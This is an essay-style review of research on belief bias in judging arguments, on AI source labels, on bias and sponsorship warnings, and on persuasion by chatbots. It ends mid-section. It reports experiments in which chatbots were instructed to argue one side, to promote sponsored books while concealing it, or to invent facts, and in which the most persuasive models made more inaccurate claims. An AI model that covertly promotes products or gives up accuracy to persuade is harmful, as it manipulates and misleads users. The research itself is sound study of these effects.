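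*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of good and flawed arguments about abortion. The good argument for legal abortion is that the rules under Roe v. Wade balanced a woman's right to control her body against an unborn child's right to life. They did this by allowing abortion only before the child could survive outside the womb, when, according to the argument, it has only the potential for life. A flawed argument for the same conclusion is that abortions have gone on for a long time and that Joe Biden, then president, supported abortion rights.

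Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their prior beliefs affected their ratings more than argument quality did. Deans-Browne and colleagues estimated that the effect of belief was about 2.5 times that of quality. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, gives a figure of roughly three for the first experiment in the published version. Stating their beliefs first might have led participants to think they were supposed to use them when rating the arguments, so in a second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The order made no apparent difference.

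The effect also appears outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitude to immigrants.

### How much larger is the effect of belief?

The figure of 2.5 is easy to over-read because it compares people at opposite ends of the belief scale and depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. The 2024 extension by Deans-Browne and colleagues shows how much the choice of bad arguments matters. They gave 152 Americans good arguments, appeals to authority, and arguments that contradicted themselves. The self-contradicting argument for legal abortion begins with the claims that abortion is safe and that women who are refused one often end up in worse health. Next comes the claim that abortion encourages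 people to treat human lives as disposable. The argument then returns to women's rights and concludes that abortion should be legal.

Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than the inconsistent ones, which scored 0.66 points higher than the appeals to authority, so the largest difference due to quality was 1.45 points. The difference in ratings between the two ends of the belief scale was about 1.95 points, only a third more.

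The researchers were surprised that people preferred arguments that undercut themselves. But these inconsistent arguments contained real evidence, whereas a president's endorsement gives readers very little to go on. Some readers may also have taken the awkward middle part of the inconsistent arguments as an honest concession.

Each step on the belief scale changed an argument's rating by only about a third of a point. If a neutral reader would give equally good arguments for either side the same rating, these averages imply that someone at the end of the scale would rate an appeal to authority for their own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. But someone only one step from the middle would rate the good opposing argument about 0.8 points above the appeal to authority. So the finding that belief outweighs quality applies to people with strong views, and quality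 should still sway people with mild views more than belief does.

### Leniency and discernment

In both the original task and the extension, the effects of belief and quality did not interact. People rated good arguments higher than bad ones by about the same amount whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) explain this kind of pattern with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes. Their participants read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and decided whether the reason supported the claim. One unsound argument was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

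Let *H* be the share of sound arguments that a person accepts and *F* the share of unsound ones they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Discernment and bias are then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*C* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Suppose one reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, while another accepts 60% and 20%. Both have a *d′* of 1.09, so they are equally discerning. But the first is more lenient, with a *C* of −0.29 compared with 0.29 for the second. Wolfe and Kurby found that people's beliefs didn't predict how discerning they were, but that people were more lenient when they believed the claim being argued for.

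This suggests that people with a stake in the conclusion can still notice whether a reason is relevant, even though they accept more bad reasons that support their own side.

The evidence for equal discernment isn't entirely consistent. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023), a standard linear analysis found no interaction between belief strength and argument quality. But when the researchers sorted the ratings into two categories and used signal detection, people told good arguments from bad ones better when their beliefs were stronger. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they think the two analyses' different assumptions may explain the discrepancy.

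### Memory and thinking style

One possible cause of the belief-consistency effect is that people fill in gaps in arguments they agree with. A supporter of gun control who reads a thin argument for it may recall other supporting facts and credit the argument with them. If so, people should be more likely to think they remember reading statements they agree with, whether or not the argument made them.

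Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, asked 112 people to rate arguments only by how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Belief still shifted ratings by 1.2 points, compared with 0.68 for quality. Participants then took a surprise memory test, in which they saw ten statements for each argument and said how sure they were that each one had appeared in the argument.

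Agreement had no consistent effect on these memories. It raised confidence by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale for statements connected with inconsistent arguments, but had no effect on confidence for those connected with good arguments. The researchers conclude that memory isn't the general explanation. But the test is indirect, since recalled knowledge could improve someone's opinion of an argument without leaving them confused about what it said.

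They suggest instead that the effect comes partly from reasonable updating and partly from an occasional shortcut. When an argument is too complicated to assess, people may judge it by whether they already believe its conclusion. If this is right, people could be especially likely to take this shortcut with long chatbot answers.

In a study of 1,325 Finnish adults who rated fallacious arguments about topics such as euthanasia and nuclear power, people were more accepting of fallacious arguments for their own side, whatever their thinking style or scientific literacy. But those who were better at scientific reasoning, or more willing to revise their views, caught more fallacies overall. Other research has found mixed results on whether reflective people are less biased, and in some experiments they were more biased.

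### Who decides that an argument is good?

To compare belief with quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from people who like or dislike the conclusion. Such a measure is hard to find. Deans-Browne and colleagues admit that the line between good and bad arguments in their original task is "inherently ambiguous".

As one check, the researchers showed 49 people pairs of arguments side by side to see whether they preferred the ones labelled good. According to Hedrih, most of these people were Democrats. Even with a balanced group, such a check measures perceived quality, so it has some of the circularity of Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong argument. Researchers can also use expert judgement, as the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West did in a test described by Deans-Browne and colleagues. They confirmed their intuitions about argument strength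 with ratings from eight philosophy experts. In that test, too, participants' beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the arguments' quality did.

But experts can't settle every disagreement about an argument. The good argument for legal abortion assumes that a fetus has only the potential for life until it can survive outside the womb. Many opponents of abortion think this is the point in dispute. Cogency is usually defined as requiring acceptable premises, so opponents who give the argument a low rating may be judging its quality sensibly, given what they believe. Some of the measured effect of belief is therefore disagreement about premises.

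Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment partly separates the effect of people's beliefs from the effect of the argument itself. Its inconsistent arguments mixed evidence for both sides of a topic, and the versions for each side used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that left-leaning participants preferred the left-leaning version and right-leaning participants the right-leaning one, and takes this to confirm that beliefs drove the ratings rather than the argument. This slightly overstates the result, because a reader who thinks the left-leaning evidence is stronger can reasonably say that the mixture supports the left-leaning conclusion better.

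Wolfe and Kurby avoid much of this problem by asking only whether the reason is relevant to the claim. People who disagree about television violence can still agree that the sex of the characters is irrelevant. But this standard is very narrow. An argument that cites an invented trial of the four-day week would meet it, because the trial would be highly relevant if it existed, and invented evidence is one of the most serious faults in a chatbot's answer.

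Researchers can also start with a good argument and damage it. Deans-Browne and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the key information from good scientific explanations and replaced it with circular restatements or information that explained nothing. This leaves much less room to dispute which version is worse. The method would also suit chatbot answers, because a researcher could break one step in the reasoning while keeping the length and fluency the same.

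Many researchers now use AI models as a cheap way to grade arguments. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a belief-consistency effect in these graders too. Across 27,756 persuasive arguments, models gave higher scores to positions that matched their training. A bare assertion for the favoured side could score higher than a well-crafted argument for the other side, even when the researchers told the model to judge only the rhetoric. The models showed the same bias when they graded essays and debates.

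Political bias in an AI grader could badly distort research on chatbots. If the grader shares a chatbot's political leanings and scores its arguments highly, while conservative readers score them lower, researchers might blame the difference on the readers' bias when some of the bias is in the grader. One safeguard is to reverse an argument's conclusion while keeping its structure, and see whether the grade changes. Zahraei and colleagues did something similar with pairs of texts that differed only in their subject.

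### Partisans' ratings of chatbot answers

The experiments on human readers above used arguments written by people. The closest large study of AI-written answers, by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, measured perceived slant instead of quality. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them.

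Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford's business school, where Hall works, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Participants rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

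Both parties saw a slant towards the Democrats' side. Democrats would have had little reason to see it if people simply thought that answers they disliked were biased and answers they liked were fair. So readers can apparently recognise which side an answer favours, even when it is their own. The death-penalty experiment asked people to judge how good the evidence was instead, and the two sides disagreed.

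A short instruction to be neutral made the models' answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans, and increased users' satisfaction. This doesn't mean that the models' reasoning improved, because an answer can seem neutral even if its arguments for each side are weak, and a one-sided answer can be well argued.

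## Experiments that change what people are told about the source

The Americans who compared chatbot answers for political slant didn't know which model had written each answer. Hiding the source is a good way to get people to judge a text on its own. To find out how much the source matters, researchers keep the text the same and change what they tell people about who wrote it.

A researcher might give three groups of readers the same argument for a four-day week, telling one group that an economist wrote it, another that ChatGPT wrote it, and the third nothing about its source. Because the researcher assigns readers to groups at random and everyone reads the same words, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the label. In most experiments of this kind, at least one label is false.

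The results are hard to interpret without the third group, which sees no label. If readers rate text labelled "economist" above text labelled "ChatGPT", the "economist" label may have raised ratings or the "ChatGPT" label may have lowered them. The unlabelled group also matters for policy because most proposals to label AI text would leave human writing unlabelled.

Psychologists call a preference for human judgement over a machine's "algorithm aversion", and the opposite preference "algorithm appreciation". Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) recount in *A moral Turing test* that people have tended to prefer human judgement in medical decisions and machine judgement in numerical tasks, such as forecasting how high a song will rank. A chatbot's argument about working hours resembles both kinds of task, because it mixes figures with advice on how to live.

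### The same fallacies under different labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, varied the quality of the arguments as well as the source label. They asked 505 American adults to read 32 short comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. For example, one comment argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. For each story, some participants saw a sound comment and others saw a fallacious one. The researchers chose fairly neutral topics, such as digital rights, to keep participants' politics from affecting their judgments.

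Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. People had in fact written all the comments with some help from AI. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5, and at the end rated how much they trusted the commenter.

| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
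| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 on average, and the label made little difference to their scores. People rated sound comments only about half a point higher than fallacious ones when they thought the writer was human, but about 1.3 points higher when they thought it was an AI.

Scepticism about AI made people reason better only in comparison with the human label. People who saw no label rated the fallacies at 2.40, if anything slightly lower than people who saw the AI label. The words "written by human" made people worse at the task, and this effect needs explaining.

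Participants who saw either of the two mainly human labels finished about three minutes sooner than the others, in a session of under half an hour, and felt just as sure of their answers. Nahar and colleagues think these people took the label as a reason to read less carefully, which is an example of Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route. Someone reading this way can still recognize a sound comment but is more likely to miss a fallacy. On this account, participants were already looking for fallacies because they had just read an introduction to them, and the AI label didn't reassure them enough to stop, but it didn't improve their judgment either.

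The unlabelled result is still a little odd. Readers presumably assume that a person wrote an ordinary comment under a news story, so the unlabelled group should have behaved like the group with the human label. Perhaps by January 2026, when the experiment ran, readers had begun to suspect that any unlabelled comment might be AI-written. Or perhaps explicitly stating that a person wrote a comment now counts in its favour.

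Mixed labels matter more in practice because so much writing is now produced by people and AI together. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas polished by a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean a machine's ideas tidied up by a person. They rated fallacies about 0.8 points higher when the label was "human with AI assistance". A campaign that has a chatbot draft its leaflets and a volunteer rewrite them could probably defend either label, and would have good reason to choose the one that gets higher ratings.

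The researchers also gave the comments to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The label hardly changed the models' ratings, but the models weren't better judges of arguments than people. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two models.

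### Do labels change how far people's beliefs move?

A reader who trusts an author less may still be persuaded. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured belief change directly. They had 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand. Some participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model", some that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

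Support for the policies shifted by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. People who saw the AI label moved about one point less than people who saw the human label, and a tenth of a point more than people who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so people hadn't just ignored the labels.

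The experiment found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real one. The data are compatible with an AI label reducing the shift by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, which is a bit under a fifth of the shift. Compared with the human label, the reduction could be as large as 2.9 points, or about 30%. So an AI label could have some effect on messages like these, but it can't have cancelled most of their influence.

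Two features of the design may have reduced the labels' effect. Both labels claimed expertise, and the researchers picked little-discussed policies on which people would be open to persuasion. Someone with no opinion about importing medicines has no reason to use the label as an excuse to dismiss the message. Older participants did react to the label. Their views moved about three points less when they thought the author was an AI rather than a human expert.

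An older and much larger set of experiments produced similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with about 54,000 people. The meta-analysis found no overall difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI did worse at changing what people said they intended to do. Few of those experiments can have involved anything like a present-day chatbot.

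### Two experiments on conspiracy beliefs that disagree

A label might matter more in a conversation, because people decide how to reply to the source as well as what to think of it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it over two rounds. The researchers told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert.

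Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label people saw made no detectable difference. Instructing the model to write more like a human made no difference either. The label "expert" only implies a human, and of the people who saw it, 21% suspected an AI and 45% clearly wrote about a person. Leaving out the suspicious participants didn't change the result.

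In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used much the same method on people with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, but got a different result. They expected the AI label to help, because people lose less face by backing down in front of a machine. Instead, confidence in COVID conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were arguing with an AI and about 13 when they thought it was a human. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies in both cases.

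To make the human believable, the researchers invented a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker. They added typing delays and spelling mistakes, and they ran the sessions only in office hours. Even so, they excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and nobody in the AI group was screened in this way, although the excluded people had similar starting beliefs to those who stayed. Around 180 people remained in the human-label group. If the 87 had changed their beliefs only as much as the AI-label group did, the human-label average would have been about 11 points, and if they hadn't changed them at all, about 9. The human label would still have some advantage in either case, but it might no longer be "nearly twice as effective".

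Participants thought the AI was less neutral than the human, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about two thirds of the difference in belief change. The researchers measured perceived neutrality after the conversation, so people may have called the source neutral because it had persuaded them. But perceived neutrality is a plausible explanation, since the human was presented as a trainee social worker, who has no obvious stake in vaccines and would probably seem unthreatening. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people may be warier of AI on health than on other topics, and warier of AI in general than they were when Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment.

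### Trust, openness and agreement

In Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, people's trust in an adviser did not predict how much its advice persuaded them. Participants judged everyday moral dilemmas, received advice and then judged them again. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones, but AI advice changed their judgements just as much. In a second study, participants talked to a real model, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they found it affected how much it persuaded them.

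Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read a message that opposed their own position. A supporter of vaccines, for instance, would read the case against vaccination. People who thought an AI had written the message were more receptive to it than people who thought a person had. They were also more willing to share it and look for more information, and they felt less animosity towards the other side. Participants saw the AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them.

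These outcomes come before any change in belief. A supporter of the four-day week who is willing to hear a chatbot argue against it hasn't yet changed their mind. But outside an experiment, most people can stop reading, so they will only respond to arguments they are willing to read.

The finding also looks less at odds with the COVID experiment when we consider which humans people were comparing the AI with. People reading a message that attacks their position probably picture its human author as an opponent. A machine seems neutral compared with an opponent, but apparently not compared with a journalist in training. "Human" covers such different people that a single preference for or against humans would be surprising.

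Garcia and colleagues studied agreement with moral judgements without labelling their source. Participants read answers to dilemmas, each with a short justification, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. In one dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push someone off a footbridge. The AI answers came from two old models in the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed correctly about two thirds of the time, helped by the AI answers' greater length, lack of typos and frequent use of the word "appropriate".

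People agreed less with answers they attributed to AI. But in footbridge-type dilemmas, they agreed more with answers that AI had actually written, which they often attributed to a person.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, in this case humans. But since participants guessed the source themselves, their opinion of a justification may have shaped their guess instead. They may have attributed justifications they found sensible to a person and ones they found cold to a machine. This would be the same kind of inference from message to source as in the Bayesian models. Separating the two explanations requires labelling the source at random, which is why the other experiments deceive participants about it.

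### Warnings about bias and money

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a far larger effect than labelling it as AI. This suggests that knowing the chatbot's goal, which the label doesn't reveal, matters more than knowing it is an AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings of political bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the economists' view and not to make anything up.

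Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and another quarter read a general caution that AI systems can be biased and are best treated as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of that group also read facts about the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant would like less.

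On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who read no warning, by 0.93 among those who read the plain partisan warning and by 0.86 among those who read the stronger one. The two warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it altogether without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. The general caution had no detectable effect. In the preprint version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), its estimated effect was less than 0.03 points.

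A Bayesian reader might react in just this way to an assistant that would oppose rent control whatever the evidence, ignoring its verdict and weighing only its reasons. But readers who are told only that AI may be biased, and not in which direction, can't know which way to adjust.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a warning about money. Across two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books used either a search page or a chatbot to choose one to keep. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named as promoted really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

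| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

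The labels and warning doubled people's accuracy in naming the promoted books but reduced how often they chose one by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The chatbot was less effective when it had to hide the promotion, presumably because this limited what it could say.

This result is closer to that of the ChatGPT experiment than it looks. Chance alone would give 20%, so the chatbot's promotion added about 41 percentage points without the labels and about 35 with them, a reduction of 14%. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anything from zero to about 30%. The shopping experiment therefore doesn't rule out a proportional reduction as large as the 28% from the strongest partisan warning.

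There are also good reasons why a "Sponsored" label should matter less. A shopper who wants a thriller isn't defending a belief, and can read the description to see whether the book appeals. Sponsorship doesn't imply that a book is bad, and in this experiment it was unrelated to quality because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Shoppers who went along with the chatbot may have lost very little, and they were no more willing than anyone else to swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers told people afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was just as large among those who had already seen the labels, so some of them can't have taken in what the labels meant.

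### Why the effects differ so much

Part of the explanation is that readers have to take more on trust with an image than with an argument. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found that warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in what the posts implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. The effect was modest but clear, and the text experiment by Gallegos and colleagues found nothing like it. An image of a busy office on a Friday is evidence about working hours only if it is a real photograph, so its value depends mostly on its origin. Learning who made the argument that rested staff make fewer mistakes, however, doesn't change how good the argument is.

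Labels mattered a great deal for the fallacies, although by that reasoning they should have mattered least there, since everything needed to judge the argument was on the page. This is probably because fallacies are hard to spot (even expert annotators often disagree about the comments that Nahar and colleagues used), and people rely on the source when checking for themselves would take effort. Labels can therefore affect the judgement of readers who would rather not check an argument, as well as those who can't.

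Identity labels affect how people feel about the source more consistently than they affect what people believe. A person can dislike getting moral advice from a machine, rate it as less trustworthy, and still decide on reflection that its argument has merit.

The effect of topic is harder to determine, because no experiment here used the same labels on both a sensitive subject and a dull one. Labels had an effect when the subject was COVID but no detectable effect when it was college athletes' pay. But those experiments also differed in the year, the model, the supposed human author and whether people read a message or held a conversation. I would put more weight on whether the label makes the source seem to take a side. The partisan warnings did this explicitly, and this explanation fits both the COVID result and the greater openness that Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found.

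### More discerning, or only more resistant?

A warning could make people reject more bad arguments while still accepting good ones, or it could make them reject more of both. In signal detection terms, the first effect raises *d′* and the second only shifts *C*. To distinguish these effects, an experiment must show people both good and bad arguments under each label, but most of these experiments used only one kind.

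DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot, for example, always argued for the economists' view. When the warnings made it less persuasive, people ended up further from that view than they would have been without them. The transcripts show that people who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which resembles the biased elaboration that Petty and Cacioppo described.

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same model, running with the same instructions. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. The facts they were given about Altman were all true, and the two parties did not differ significantly in how strongly they reacted. If accurate facts can turn either party against the same chatbot, the reaction is not a good guide to whether the chatbot is wrong. Still, about three quarters of the persuasive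 effect remained even with the strongest warning.

AI labels cause the same indiscriminate doubt about headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that the label lowered belief even in headlines that were true or written by humans. Readers who doubt true and false headlines alike will believe fewer falsehoods, but they will be no better at telling which headlines are false.

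Nahar and colleagues used both good and bad arguments. People told them apart about as well with an AI label as with no label, but less well with a human label. The main benefit of disclosure rules may therefore be to stop people from passing off AI text as human, rather than to put readers on their guard, which is the usual case for them. Ballot and colleagues make the related point that anyone who wants to mislead people has a reason to hide that AI wrote the text. But disclosure rules wouldn't help with fallacies that humans wrote, and readers were lenient about anything with a human label.

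A few findings suggest that people can be selective about which arguments persuade them. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, a model defended its moral advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, but absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. People seem to have checked only that the advice wasn't ridiculous. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect. If labels reduce the persuasiveness of weak arguments more than that of strong ones, that would be a sign of discernment.

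Participants in the fallacy experiment liked having no disclosure least, which is a reason not to remove labels altogether. A more useful disclosure would help readers see what to look for. Someone who learns that an assistant has instructions to argue for the four-day week knows that it may have left out failures, such as the hospital that gave it up, and can ask about them. Someone who reads only "This text was generated by AI" has no particular reason to ask. Researchers could test whether people would ask by having a chatbot argue soundly with some people and badly with others, and disclosing its instructions to half of each group. If disclosure works as its supporters hope, it should reduce the persuasiveness of the bad arguments much more than that of the sound ones.

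## Live conversations in which AI tries to change minds

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, participants talk with a chatbot and can question it, which readers of a labelled comment can't do with its author. Participants rate their support for a policy before and after discussing it with the chatbot for several minutes. A control group does the same but chats about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. If people who discussed a four-day week end up 10 points more in favour of it than the control group, the conversation had a persuasive effect of 10 points.

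Answers drift a little even in the control group. In *Just the Facts*, believers in a conspiracy theory who talked to an AI only about pets, firefighters or American healthcare still lowered their belief by 1.4 points. People selected for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again.

Researchers in these experiments tell the chatbot which side to argue, whatever the user thinks, so it doesn't behave like an ordinary assistant. They also pay participants to talk to it. This design measures belief change well, but it can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth unless somebody also checks whether what the AI said was true.

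### Claim density and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest tests of this kind. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models argued about 707 political issues in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, two techniques from research on human campaigning, both did worse than that plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

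Instructions that led to more fact-checkable claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation across the eight sets of instructions was 0.76, but with a wide margin of error, from 0.05 to 0.99. Differences in claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. These results don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts can also change other things about an argument.

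An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The table shows the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models, with and without the instruction to use facts.

| Model | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
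| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Asking a model for evidence made it less accurate, probably because a model that has to produce 25 facts in one conversation runs out of facts it can state accurately. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded most, the AI made 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate. In the average condition, it made 5.6 claims and 16% were inaccurate.

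Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made these arguments more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. That test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy and persuasiveness also don't always trade off. One form of extra training, in which models copied earlier successful conversations, made them more accurate and no less persuasive.

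### Do people weigh claims or count them?

The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues set AI against debaters and other human persuaders. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. If listeners had given less weight to false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Listeners also said how much they thought their partner had lied or made things up, but their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

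The researchers list three explanations for why more claims persuade people more, but their data can't separate them. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener, so that a parent ignores 29 claims about the four-day week and changes their mind over the one about childcare. Or people might just count the claims and take a large number as a sign that the case is strong. Under the first two explanations, people could be weighing every claim sensibly as they read it, except that they can't tell which ones are false.

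### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand investigated which parts of a persuasive conversation change people's minds. They recruited 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the procedure for each group.

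| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI had to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The statement they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
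| The AI had to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Two of the changes check how belief was measured. One leaves participants' own evidence out of the statement they rate, and the other has them rate their belief first. Someone who believes the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to wave might stop believing the point about the flag but still believe the theory. If the statement mentions the flag, their rating will fall anyway. Leaving such details out made no detectable difference, so people were doubting the theory itself.

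Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. The other removals could still have weakened it somewhat, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the original effect.

*Just the Facts* may not conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose disclosure cut persuasion roughly in half. Announcing the aim in *Just the Facts* reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the margin of error allows a reduction of up to 6.1, which is more than half the effect (about 5.5). The two announcements also differed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people which side the chatbot would argue for, what method it would use and that it had been instructed to conceal its goal. Learning about the concealment gave people a reason for suspicion that those in *Just the Facts* didn't have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which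 part of their disclosure reduced persuasion.

When instructed to argue without facts, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, the AI used its first message to ask the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. The instruction also removed logical argument and nearly all mention of sources, so the experiment shows that facts, logical argument and sources matter in combination, but not which of them matters most.

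The short replies are evidence against the idea that more claims make a reply more persuasive. They contained about half as many words as the originals and 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, having 8.5 fewer should have made the short replies about 2.6 points less effective. Instead, they reduced belief by nearly 3 points more than the originals did, and the margin of error extends only to their being 1.5 points less effective. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted claims differently and conspiracy theories aren't policies. Still, it suggests that a few well-targeted facts can persuade people as much as many facts can.

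The researchers also found that belief fell further in conversations where the AI's first message rebutted the participant's evidence or cited sources and experts. Building rapport in that message made no difference, although *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success in arguments over reasoning questions.

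### Reasons, or the appearance of reasons?

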